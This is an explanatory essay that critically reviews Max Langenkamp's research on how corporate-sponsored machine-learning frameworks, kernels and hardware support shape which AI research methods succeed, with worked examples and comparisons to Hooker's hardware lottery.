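# Max Langenkamp on how corporate machine-learning frameworks steer AI research

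## What Langenkamp studied, and what a machine-learning framework does

Researchers build nearly all current AI models with machine-learning frameworks, which are free software libraries, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, for defining a model and training it on data. In 2022 Max Langenkamp, then a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that these libraries and the free tools around them influence the direction of AI research, and that people who study the course of AI had largely ignored them. He called these libraries and tools machine learning open source software, or MLOSS. Anyone may read, use and change open source code, but companies still pay for much of the work on it. Google employs most of the developers of TensorFlow and JAX, and Meta employs most of those who work on PyTorch.

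Langenkamp set out the argument in three places. The first was a master's thesis, *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (May 2022), advised by the MIT computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. A paper with the same title, by Langenkamp and Yue (2022), followed in July at a conference on AI, ethics and society; Daniel Yue was a doctoral student at Harvard Business School. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also wrote a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about risks from AI, and presented machine-learning open-source software (MLOSS) as a possible means of governing the technology. Langenkamp had earlier held policy roles at a Georgetown University think tank and in the White House science office, and later moved to the security of DNA synthesis, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Max Langenkamp*.

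### A framework at work on a small model

Frameworks exist because most people who apply machine learning do not want to rewrite its algorithms from scratch, according to *Should I use TensorFlow* (2016). Some early frameworks, such as Theano (Montréal) and Caffe (Berkeley), came from universities. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch the following year.

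Suppose a researcher wants a model that takes one number, x, and predicts another, y. The model has two layers, each with a single adjustable number, or weight. In a framework the researcher writes something close to this:

```
h = relu(w1 * x)
prediction = w2 * h
loss = (prediction - y) ** 2
```

The function relu turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If x = 2 and y = 7, and the starting weights are w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 2, the first line gives h = 3, the second gives a prediction of 6, and the third gives a loss of 1. The loss measures the prediction's error.

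Training means changing the weights so that the loss falls. This requires gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The framework computes them by automatic differentiation, so the researcher doesn't have to write any calculus in the three lines of code. It records the operations that led to the loss and works back through them, applying the chain rule of calculus at every step. Here the loss changes by −2 per unit of the prediction. The prediction is w2 times h, so the loss changes by −2 × 3 = −6 per unit of w2 and by −2 × 2 = −4 per unit of h. One layer further back, it changes by −4 × 2 = −8 per unit of w1. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.58 and 2.06, the prediction moves to about 6.51, and the loss drops from 1 to about 0.24.

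In a real model the weights are large matrices holding millions or billions of numbers. Ordinary processors are too slow for the multiplications, so researchers use accelerators, which are chips built for fast parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that carries out that operation on a given accelerator. The researcher can write `w2 * h` without knowing which kernel will run, provided somebody has written a good one for that chip.

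Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that programmers standardised differentiation so early because it takes many tedious steps that hardly vary from one model to the next. Preparing a dataset takes few steps, but they differ with every dataset, and no single tool had become standard for that work when the two were writing.

### Graph and eager execution

Frameworks have differed in when they do the arithmetic. Under graph execution, TensorFlow's original default, the three lines above only build a graph, which is a description of the whole calculation. The framework computes the numbers when the user gives a separate command to run the graph with x = 2 and y = 7. A researcher who prints h after the first line therefore sees a description of that step instead of its value, 3. Under eager execution, also called the imperative style, each line runs at once, as in ordinary Python. PyTorch works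 this way. The researcher can look at the value of h immediately, or write a plain "if" statement that sends the model down a different path when h is large.

Waiting gives the framework the entire graph in advance, so it can merge the first multiplication and the relu into a single kernel and avoid a slow trip to memory between them. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell accept that TensorFlow's graphs were the more efficient design, but several of the people Langenkamp interviewed found them counter-intuitive and said this had led them to PyTorch. Google adopted the imperative style too with TensorFlow 2, which came out in 2019, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024).

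### Interviews and GitHub data

Langenkamp drew on 23 interviews with machine-learning practitioners, case studies, and records of contributions to GitHub, the site where most open-source developers store and share their code. Every interviewee described open-source machine-learning tools as a crucial part of the job.

Langenkamp's 23 interviewees are an ordinary number for this kind of research. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers about how they keep models running in production. For *Public-private funding models in open source software development*, Osborne (2024) interviewed 25 people, all maintainers or funders of one library, scikit-learn. Langenkamp's smaller sample, however, had to represent a whole field and its tools.

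Interviews on this scale are good for finding mechanisms. If several people independently say they changed framework because the old one was hard to debug, then that happens, and researchers can look for it elsewhere. But the interviews are poor evidence of how often it happens or how much it matters. Because all 23 interviewees used PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow, the sample has nobody who avoided all three, perhaps because a favoured method ran badly in them. Such a person would be the best witness to the claim that frameworks steer research. Practitioners also can't easily say what they would have worked on with different tools.

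In his thesis, Langenkamp also used the GitHub data to compare the cost of MLOSS with its economic benefits. He concluded that the average dollar invested corresponds to at least $100 of value worldwide, or $30 billion in 2022. These figures imply a cost of at most about $300 million that year.

Both sides of that ratio are uncertain. Estimating the cost from GitHub means converting contributions into hours and hours into pay, and GitHub records only public work. It largely misses the work of a chipmaker's engineers who write closed-source kernels and of a sponsor's internal testers. If the true cost were three times higher, the return would fall from $100 to about $33. The benefit is even less certain, because somebody has to decide how much of the value of AI products to credit to the free tools underneath them. Without PyTorch, companies would have used another library or paid for one,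 so PyTorch's own contribution is the value it adds over those alternatives, which is much harder to estimate than the total. The $100 is also an average, so it doesn't show what one more dollar would bring. The estimate seems reasonable as a rough sign that cheap software supports a large industry, and its order of magnitude could still be right despite some error. It doesn't show whether the software pushes research in one direction or another.

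### Three effects

That second question is the one the interviews address. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell report three main effects of MLOSS on the field.

They define standardisation as "the widespread adoption of a single technology or technique". They found it in the kinds of model people use, since anyone with the right hardware could by then download a model with more than 170 billion parameters. They also found it in the frameworks. In 2016 MXNet, Theano, TensorFlow, Caffe2 and Torch all had a large share of users, but by 2022 practitioners in the West had settled on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. On Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers to their code, these three accounted for 62%, 7% and 1% of public implementations in June 2022, though the two authors thought the figure for JAX was too low because DeepMind had publicly adopted it. Such figures depend heavily on who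 is counted. TensorFlow was still the most popular library in 2020 according to the AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, which used the "stars" that GitHub users give to projects they like. Finally, they found standardisation in the experience of using the tools, most clearly in TensorFlow's move to the imperative style.

The second effect is easier experimentation. Tools can speed up the work. PyTorch Lightning, for example, is an add-on that summarises a model's weights, which can save hours of debugging. Tools may also change which ideas occur to people. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give the example of the Tree-LSTM, a network that takes the shape of each sentence's grammatical tree and so has a different structure for every input. They write that such designs were "previously unimaginable" with graph-based tools. That overstates it, since graph frameworks had loop and branch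 operators, but these were awkward, and a researcher with a week to try something out may well not bother. Of their examples, this one comes closest to showing a framework affecting the content of research as well as its pace.

Open projects create communities by bringing users and developers into contact. Users report bugs, write tutorials and sometimes become contributors. Langenkamp came across several major contributors who had started as users and were later hired by the sponsoring company.

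In the thesis, Langenkamp describes the three effects as the mechanisms by which open-sourcing creates economic value, whereas in the forum summary they are the ways in which MLOSS shapes AI. For example, a community that answers questions quickly creates value by making everybody more productive, but it affects the direction of research only if some methods have such a community and others lack one. Langenkamp goes on to argue that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has gained from this kind of imbalance.

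### Software and the AI production function

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell observed that writers on the drivers of AI had focused on computing power and, to a lesser extent, data and algorithms. They knew of no detailed study of open-source tools in general. Brookings' *How open source software shapes AI policy* similarly argued that policymakers rarely discuss open-source code, though it affects nearly every issue in AI policy. The tools remain at least as common, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open source as a cultural and technical norm in machine learning, with PyTorch among its first examples.

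The two authors infer too quickly from this ubiquity that the tools must play a large role in shaping AI. Universal use shows that the field depends on the tools, but showing that they steer it also requires evidence that they make some kinds of work easier than others. Every laboratory uses electricity as well, and nobody thinks electricity favours one kind of neural network over another.

Separately, they criticised a way of modelling AI progress, borrowed from economics, because it takes no account of the dependencies that its inputs share. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had proposed in 2018 that researchers model an "AI production function", which would relate progress to inputs such as compute (computing power), talent, data and investment. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell read this as a relative of the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to relate a firm's output to its capital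 and labour. With compute C, data D and talent T, a function of that type looks like this:

Y = A × C^a × D^b × T^c

Y is progress, the exponents set how much each input counts, and A stands for everything else that makes the inputs more productive. The inputs multiply one another, but each enters as a separate quantity, so doubling compute always multiplies progress by 2^a, whatever software the laboratory runs. If the new chips come from a maker whose kernels are poor, the laboratory has twice the arithmetic capacity on paper but can use only some of it, and the reason does not appear in the formula.

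They also complain that people who use such functions tend to treat deep learning as all of AI. Probabilistic programs, in which the programmer writes knowledge about the world into the model, can need far less data, so the same exponents would not fit them.

Both criticisms apply to a more recent version. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, an economist's case for democratic control of the technology, names data, compute, expertise and energy as the key inputs. The production function in that brief comes from measurements of language models, and it adds terms together instead of multiplying them:

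L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the prediction error, N the size of the model and D the amount of training data; A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and however much data it had. The equation has no term for frameworks. A faster kernel would count only as cheaper compute, and a framework that made some other kind of model practical would not count at all. However, unlike Langenkamp's alternative, the equation gives numbers that a company can use to plan a budget. Software may also be left out because a library that every competitor has for free cannot explain why one of them is ahead, although it might explain why they are all doing similar research.

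### The Wardley map

The alternative is a Wardley map, a diagram from business strategy that shows what a product depends on, and what those things depend on in turn. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell start with a use, building deep-learning models, and list the capabilities it needs: frameworks, pretrained models, data and hardware. They then place each capability above the ones it relies on.

Their worked example goes from the framework down to the chip, and the small model from earlier can illustrate it. The researcher writes the three lines in PyTorch. A compiler below PyTorch then turns the model into efficient instructions for a chip. The compiler in their example is Facebook's Glow, which could, for instance, merge the multiplication and the relu. It depends on an intermediate representation, a common format for describing models, so that nobody has to write a separate translator for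 every pairing of framework and chip. Their example uses the ONNX format, which represents the model as a list of operations: multiply, relu, multiply, subtract, square. An Nvidia GPU at the bottom does the arithmetic.

This layered view shows that the intermediate representation depends on both the frameworks above it and the hardware below it, so a change in either can disrupt it. A production function with separate terms for compute and talent can't represent that dependency.

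The two authors did not intend the map to be complete, but it leaves out an important link, CUDA, which is Nvidia's own software layer for programming its GPUs. Most PyTorch users with an Nvidia GPU never used Glow or ONNX, because their code reached the chip through CUDA. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's products, so a map that included it would show a much tighter bond between framework and hardware than one with an open format in the middle.

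A Wardley map also has a horizontal axis, with less developed capabilities on the left. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell used it to forecast where attention would go next, reasoning that it moves to whatever is immature enough to hold back everything else. By 2022, writing a model in a framework was no longer difficult, so they expected interest to shift elsewhere, and quoted PyTorch's co-creator Soumith Chintala as saying "the next war is compilers for the frameworks".

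## How well-supported tools draw researchers towards some methods

The Wardley map shows what depends on a framework, but not whether frameworks favour one kind of research over another. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that they do, and that deep learning has benefited at the expense of approaches such as probabilistic programming and automated planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell do not number their steps, but the argument comes down to five claims:

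1. Small differences in effort change which tool researchers use.
2. They also change which problems researchers choose.
3. Deep learning has far better tools than its rivals.
4. So part of deep learning's dominance reflects better support, not greater merit.
5. Dominance attracts still more support, and the cycle starts again.

The interviews support the claim about the choice of tools. The two authors have no separate evidence for the claim about the choice of problems, which they say they believe based on how readily people changed frameworks.

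### Changing tools and changing subjects

People did change framework readily, including the interviewees who left TensorFlow's graphs for PyTorch. According to Ba Alawi's *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025), a mistake in the old TensorFlow often appeared only when the user ran the finished graph, and the error message could lead into TensorFlow's internal C++ code, whereas PyTorch usually pointed to the faulty line of Python. PyTorch won these users even though it was at first poorly suited to running models in commercial products. Ba Alawi, like Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, attributes Google's later switch to the imperative style largely to pressure from users and from PyTorch.

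The move to PyTorch is poor evidence of how strongly tools affect researchers' choice of methods, because changing framework is much easier than changing subject. A network that works in TensorFlow will also work in PyTorch, so a researcher who switches gives up nothing scientific, and saving a few hours of debugging can be reason enough. Somebody who leaves planning for deep learning gives up years of training, a set of colleagues and perhaps the question that first interested them. Saving two days on installation will sway only a person who was nearly indifferent. Still, there may be a fair number of such people, mostly new doctoral students who have not yet spent years on any approach. It is therefore plausible that tools influence the choice of methods, since the field could look quite different after a decade if every year's intake leans slightly towards the approach with better tools.

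Later work has not filled this gap. Mince, Dinh and colleagues argue in *The Grand Illusion* (2023) that friction between tools keeps researchers close to mainstream ideas, but they measured how well the frameworks' functions run on different chips, not which subjects researchers took up.

### Planning software and job adverts

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compared PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open-source planner, to show how unequal the tools are. Installing Fast Downward meant downloading a compressed bundle of files and configuring it by hand. When they searched the web for solutions to problems, they usually found no answer and had to turn to the project's own forum. A PyTorch user can usually find a solution with one search, among tens of thousands of posts. The two authors attribute much of the difference to PyTorch's team of full-time engineers.

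PyTorch was clearly the easier tool, but this does not show that anyone left planning for that reason. The causation may run the other way, since people write few forum posts about a tool with few users. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell partly accept this. They write that the prevailing approach in a field drives the creation of tools for it, and that hardware, prestigious benchmarks and commercial uses help determine which approach prevails.

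They also argue that tools influence researchers through the job market. Companies adopted deep-learning software because it was reliable and easy to use, which created jobs and gave researchers a reason to learn it. In 2022 they found more than 15,000 adverts on the job site Indeed containing the phrase "deep learning", compared with 40 containing "probabilistic programming" and 8 containing "automated planning".

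Counts of phrases exaggerate the gap. An employer who wants the same skills may ask for "Bayesian statistics" or "scheduling" instead, while "deep learning" was by then a popular label among employers. The gap would no doubt remain large in a better count, but that count still wouldn't separate demand due to good tools from demand due to what deep learning could do, such as recognise speech or translate text.

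One of their own examples suggests that people still choose methods on merit when enough depends on the choice. Engineers who verify flight software use theorem provers, which are close relatives of planners, because deep learning cannot guarantee that a program has no bugs. They have not switched, even though deep learning tools are easier to install. The timing also weakens the argument. Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, three years before Google released TensorFlow, and Alex Krizhevsky, then a student in Toronto, wrote much of the GPU code for it himself. Corporate frameworks can't explain that result, though they may explain some of what followed.

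Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to judge how alternatives to deep learning would have fared with similar resources. Yet they state, without that caution, that popular tools have fostered work on deep learning that does not follow directly from its scientific merit. This is almost certainly true if it means only that some of the work is partly due to convenience. They would need a rough estimate of convenience's effect before the claim could explain deep learning's dominance.

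### Tree-LSTMs before eager frameworks

The Tree-LSTM is a more direct test, because here Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that a tool changed which designs researchers could think of. A Tree-LSTM combines the words of a sentence in the order that its grammar suggests. For "dogs chase cats" it combines "chase" with "cats" and then adds "dogs". For "old dogs bark" it starts with "old" and "dogs". Under eager execution, one short function can handle both:

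```
def encode(node):
    if node.is_word:
        return vector[node.word]
    return combine(encode(node.left), encode(node.right))
```

The function calls itself until it reaches single words, so Python simply follows whatever tree it receives.

Graph execution makes this awkward. The developers of the programming language Julia pointed out in *On Machine Learning and Programming Languages* (2017) that TensorFlow was really a second language inside Python. Python's "if" therefore runs while the graph is being built and can't react to a sentence that comes later. A user could build a new graph for every sentence, but that is slow. Or the user could list the nodes of each tree from the words upwards and loop over the list with TensorFlow's loop operator instead of Python's. Each pass would look up the results for a node's two branches in a table, combine them and store the answer. This takes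 much more code and is harder to debug.

Researchers had nevertheless imagined and built such networks. Kai Sheng Tai, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published the Tree-LSTM in early 2015, before either TensorFlow or PyTorch came out, and Socher had been training simpler networks on parse trees for several years. Their code used Torch, PyTorch's predecessor, which also ran each step immediately. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell credit "Torch's imperative style", so they may have had the older library in mind. They are right that this style suits the design, because it made the networks less work to build.

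Eager execution also doesn't solve the problem of speed. Accelerators work best when they perform many identical operations together, but sentences with differently shaped trees have few matching operations at the same step. In February 2017, when PyTorch was still new, a team at Google presented TensorFlow Fold, which collects matching operations from different trees and runs them as a group. Fold was built on graph-based TensorFlow.

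Although tree-shaped networks had become easier to write, the field moved to the transformer, a 2017 design that treats every sentence the same way and fits easily into a fixed graph. Transformers gave better results, perhaps partly because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, for which good kernels already existed.

### Capsule networks and missing kernels

A method that lacks such kernels starts at a disadvantage. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe this problem in their own research on capsule networks. A unit in an ordinary network produces a single number, while a capsule produces a vector or a small matrix, so it can represent, for example, an object's position and angle as well as its presence.

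Image networks rely on convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across a picture and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath. All the main frameworks have tuned kernels for this. In the capsule version, each number becomes a matrix. If the matrices are 4 by 4, each multiplication becomes a matrix product with 64 multiplications. The data also has extra dimensions that the tuned kernels can't handle.

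The operation ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but not on accelerators, according to a summary Adrian Colyer published in June 2019. Barham and Isard could rewrite it as a series of operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported. This was the fastest option, but it meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. They could also use a compiler to generate a new kernel. When they tried this on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced a kernel that was still eight times slower than it should have been. Another search beat hand-tuned code in about 17 minutes, but a model has many operations, and a researcher who keeps changing them would have to wait repeatedly.

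Barham and Isard call this a "performance cliff". They say it persists because compiler writers concentrate on the few large kernels that frameworks use, while framework designers offer only those operations because nothing else runs fast. Even a modest improvement, such as letting programmers refer to a dimension as "height" instead of by its number, is hard to try out because the kernels require data in a fixed order. This feedback loop is like the one Langenkamp describes, but its mechanism is clearer and doesn't depend on what any sponsor wants.

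Researchers may have dropped capsule networks for reasons other than slow speed. Barham and Isard argue only that inflexible software slows innovative research. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, note that nobody had managed to make the original design work on datasets of a reasonable size, despite major efforts, and argue that this is most likely impossible. The design was meant to break an object down into a tree of parts, but they found no such tree in the trained networks. Capsule networks were also supposed to be more robust, which Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) dispute in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*.

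Researchers also tried to work around the lack of a fast kernel. An algorithm in *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) flattens the input so that the calculations can run in parallel, but it also has to copy the data once for each output channel, the kind of waste Barham and Isard complained about. Poor kernels may have made it slower and more expensive to discover the faults in capsule networks or to find a better version, but if Mitterreiter and colleagues are right, a faster kernel would not have fixed the original design.

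### When the tools adapt

Gaps in the tools also give people a reason to fill them. The best example concerns attention, the part of a transformer that computes a score for every pair of words to determine how much one draws on the other. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, computes attention without storing the full table of scores. This saves a lot of time and memory, but the kernel supports only a few variants of attention.

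Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Attention*, called the result a "software lottery", echoing Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery". A researcher whose variant has no kernel gets slow runs and memory errors, and may abandon the idea. This seems to have happened with ALiBi, a method that lowers the scores of distant words. According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention*, the post that launched the tool, MosaicML, a company that trained language models, eventually replaced ALiBi with a rival method and gave "lack of kernel support" as the main reason. Missing software changed the choice of method in this case, though the account is second-hand and comes from people promoting a tool to fix the problem. The choice was also a small one, between two ways of representing word positions in a transformer.

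The remedy was FlexAttention, which Dong and colleagues, most of them at Meta, added to PyTorch. The user writes only the rule that changes the score. For ALiBi it is close to this:

```
def alibi(score, b, h, q_idx, kv_idx):
    return score + slope[h] * (kv_idx - q_idx)
```

If the tenth word attends to the seventh and the slope is 0.5, the score falls by 1.5. PyTorch translates the function into low-level code, inserts it into an attention kernel that engineers wrote by hand, and computes the gradients. If a rule hides some words completely, such as everything more than 1,024 places back, the kernel skips whole blocks of the table.

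Dong and colleagues found that FlexAttention ran at between 0.68 and 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on attention variants that FlashAttention-2 already supported. In complete systems, FlexAttention made training up to 2.4 times faster and text generation about twice as fast. By March 2026, dozens of papers had cited it and more than a thousand code repositories had adopted it, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*.

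But FlexAttention fell further behind the hand-tuned kernels. It ran at about 80% of the speed of FlashAttention-3 when it came out and only about 60% by the time of that post, although both had improved. The gap was much wider on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of GPUs, because fast attention there needs techniques that FlexAttention's original kernels could not express. Researchers who found a promising variant then needed a specialist to rewrite it. PyTorch's developers responded by building FlexAttention on top of FlashAttention-4, which made it 1.2 to 3.2 times faster on demanding workloads. That version still could not train a variant with an adjustable table of score corrections, so users who needed that had to go back to the slower kernels.

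So tools do adapt, and anyone who argues that frameworks shut out new ideas has to account for that. In this case the repair took about two years and needed more work when the chips changed. It also covered only methods that fit into the existing attention kernel, so FlexAttention doesn't help with a capsule convolution or a planner. Meta's engineers had good reason to do this work for attention because transformers were widely used by then, and the last of the five claims predicts that support will grow in this way.

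### Adoption and forecasts since 2022

PyTorch had a 62% share on Papers with Code in June 2022, but that count included code that used none of the three leading frameworks. Without that code, its share was 62 out of 70, or 89%, so it had less room to grow than the 62% figure suggests. For 2023, Ba Alawi reports that PyTorch's share was about 80% among papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that named a framework. The 62% and 80% figures have different bases, so they don't show a rise. Ba Alawi's survey also contains charts marked as placeholders, so its numbers should be treated with some caution. It also reports that TensorFlow was still slightly ahead in a 2023 survey of software developers, which suggests that PyTorch's lead in research had not simply carried over into industry.

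Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025, so nobody can extend the original series or use the site to check one of Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's forecasts. They gave a 75% chance that PyTorch and JAX would both be among the site's top three frameworks, outside China, in January 2027. The forecast is probably right in substance, but both frameworks were already in the top three when they made it, so JAX only had to avoid being overtaken.

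They also gave a 90% chance that Python would be the most popular language for machine learning in 2027. With a month to go, this looks almost certain. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX users all still work mainly in Python, and the language has spread to jobs that used to require C++. PyTorch's new attention kernels, for instance, use an Nvidia tool for writing GPU code in Python. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25, the two forecasts would score 0.0625 and 0.01 if both came true. Those are good scores, but the predictions were fairly safe. They hardly test the feedback loop, because popular software tends to stay popular for five years whether it became popular on merit or because it was well supported.

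AI coding assistants could now strengthen the loop or weaken it. They are trained on public code, which contains far more PyTorch than Fast Downward, so they will probably suggest PyTorch to a user who has no preference, and make fewer mistakes with it. But an assistant can also install an awkward planner, interpret its error messages and translate a model from one library to another, chores that Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought kept people away. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give assistants tasks that leave the method open. A request for a delivery schedule could show whether an assistant uses a planner at all, while a request for an image classifier would show only which deep-learning library it chooses.

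## How frameworks tie research to particular hardware

A researcher who chooses a framework also accepts how well or badly it supports different chips. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell say little about this. They argue that large companies fund MLOSS partly for indirect control over the field, which can show in the defaults they set. Their two examples are the types of hardware that PyTorch supports and whether Hugging Face, which distributes models and tools for running them, prioritizes chips from the British firm Graphcore or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They don't estimate how hard it is for a user to go against such a default, or show that one changed anyone's research. Otherwise hardware appears mainly as the bottom layer of the Wardley map and as one of several influences on which approach to AI prevails. Langenkamp's thesis lists it among the factors others had already studied.

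### CUDA

In PyTorch, a researcher with an Nvidia GPU moves a model onto it with a line like this:

```
model.to("cuda")
```

Everyday PyTorch code includes the name of an Nvidia product, although anybody may use the framework. A researcher switching to another chip can easily change the name, but PyTorch also needs a kernel that runs each operation on that chip. If there is none, the program stops, or it sends the data to the CPU for that step and back, which is slow. If there is one, its programmers may have tuned it for matrices of a different size.

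Nvidia's GPUs were already standard equipment for AI research when Facebook's engineers began PyTorch in 2016, so the engineers built many features specifically for those GPUs, according to Сизов (2026), in *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia*. Researchers have since added their own CUDA kernels, which somebody has to translate before they will run on another company's chip. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, report that vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models to many users, mainly support Nvidia on a new model's release day, with passable coverage for AMD. Anyone who wants to try the model that week therefore has a reason to rent an Nvidia GPU, even if another chip would be cheaper.

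Developers wrote for the chips that users had, and users bought the chips that the software supported, so PyTorch could become tied to Nvidia's GPUs without Meta favouring Nvidia. Meta sponsors PyTorch but buys GPUs rather than selling them. Nvidia was the main beneficiary, which makes PyTorch's compatibility an awkward example of a sponsor's control. Google is a better example because it makes both TPUs and JAX. In *The Diversity Crisis of Software Engineering for AI*, Adams and Khomh studied GitHub data on 20 popular frameworks and concluded that companies drive the leading ones and optimise them for particular cloud services.

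### Hooker's hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues more broadly in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available hardware and software affect which research ideas succeed. A hardware lottery occurs when an idea succeeds because it suits them, and not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea can also fail because it suits them poorly, and people then take its failure as evidence against it.

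The main example is the deep neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to find its gradients. Yet the field didn't widely accept deep networks as promising until about three decades after the main ideas appeared. Hooker attributes much of the delay to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU handles complicated sequences of instructions well, but its data must pass through a narrow channel to and from memory.

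Neural networks, by contrast, need hardware that can do many calculations in parallel. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications, but none of the million numbers in the answer depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of simple units can work on many of them at once. Researchers pointed out the need for such parallel machines in the early 1980s. Most of the specialised AI computers companies then built suited logic programming instead, and the few neural-network chips were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market.

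GPUs had a market because people wanted video games. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs were also good at multiplying matrices. Hooker compares a Google project from 2012, which used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats, with a paper from a year later that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned Lisp or Prolog, languages well suited to rules and logical expressions. Writing neural networks in either was cumbersome, so most people who worked on them used lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker argues that the long popularity of rule-based AI can't be separated from how well it fitted these tools. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell make a similar argument about deep learning, though in Hooker's example it was the approach with poor tools.

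There is good historical evidence that unsuitable chips delayed neural networks, but it is harder to say by how much. Deep networks also needed large collections of labelled images, which arrived late too. Hooker thinks a breakthrough requires several conditions at once and that any one of them can hold it back, so it is difficult to attribute most of a delay to one condition. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks did eventually succeed. Ideas that lost out for good would be stronger evidence of lasting harm, but they are much harder to identify.

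Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised. A general-purpose processor runs most methods tolerably, whereas a TPU runs matrix multiplication very fast but speeds up other operations much less. A researcher who uses an uncommon method therefore gives up more speed than before. The essay's main evidence for this is Barham and Isard's trouble with capsule networks, a single case with the weaknesses already described.

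Luck plays a large part in Hooker's account of why an idea wins. The engineers who designed GPUs for games were not trying to revive neural networks. Langenkamp is more interested in how the tools that help an idea win are shaped by the companies that pay for them, which have reasons to support one thing over another. Together, their arguments suggest that a chipmaker could influence which ideas succeed by paying for the right kernels, though neither Hooker's essay nor the forum summary goes that far. The summary doesn't mention Hooker, and the conference paper's reference list in Crossref, a registry of academic publications, doesn't include the essay, so it is safer to call the arguments complementary than to call one an extension of the other.

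### When chips follow algorithms

Companies also design chips to suit algorithms that have already succeeded. Google built TPUs for neural networks because neural networks worked, so the good fit between them is partly a result of that success. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues more generally that researchers can direct hardware design as well as follow it. It recommends writing algorithms and tools for expected chips before they go on sale, partly to help create a market for them.

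Hooker's essay already contains a reply. Hooker accepts that hardware was catching up with machine-learning research and gives the example of unstructured pruning, which removes the individual weights that matter least in a trained network. If 90% of the weights become zero, 90% of the multiplications are unnecessary, but a chip that multiplies whole blocks of numbers performs them anyway. Hooker expected later chips or kernels to fix this, because researchers widely agreed that pruning was useful.

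A new chip took two to three years to develop and typically cost $30 million to $80 million, and it paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore designed for methods with known commercial uses, and a method with no users yet was unlikely to get its own chip. On this view, new methods fell further behind as each generation of chips made the established ones faster.

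That seems right about newcomers, but the objection still limits how much of recent history luck can explain. If specialised chips were built for a method because it worked well, its later advantage comes partly from merit. The GPU episode is better evidence for a lottery because the chip came first. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the effect also has a benefit, since suitable hardware speeds up progress by concentrating effort on what is practical. Its example of a method that may lose out is text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. The example is weak because most text diffusion models are transformers and depend on the same large matrix multiplications.

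### Measuring portability

Hooker also worked with Mince and others to test portability, meaning how easily the same code runs on a different kind of chip. For each framework, they took the 20 functions that appeared most often in a large collection of Python files, plus five random functions from each tenth of the popularity ranking. After exclusions, this left 63 for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX. They adapted the frameworks' own tests and ran them mainly on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

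| Framework | Failed wholly or partly on GPU | Failed wholly or partly on TPU | Slower on TPU than on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The speed figures cover only functions that worked on both chips. Among these, 81.4% of the PyTorch functions ran more than ten times slower on the TPU, while 91.8% of the JAX functions ran faster there. JAX worked well on the same TPU, so the software, rather than the chip itself, can explain most of PyTorch's failures. Google's engineers built JAX around XLA, the compiler that turns programs into instructions for TPUs, whereas PyTorch reached XLA through a separate add-on.

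Even among PyTorch's most-used functions, 46% failed on Google's TPU, while none failed on Nvidia's GPU. But functions in Google's own framework, JAX, failed no more often on the GPU than on the TPU, so a company can design a framework for its own hardware without shutting out a competitor's.

The largest slowdown was for `torch.argsort`, which returns the positions of a list's items in sorted order. For the list 30, 10, 20, it returns 1, 2, 0, because the smallest number is in position 1, counting from zero. The test took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948.210 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,040 times as long.

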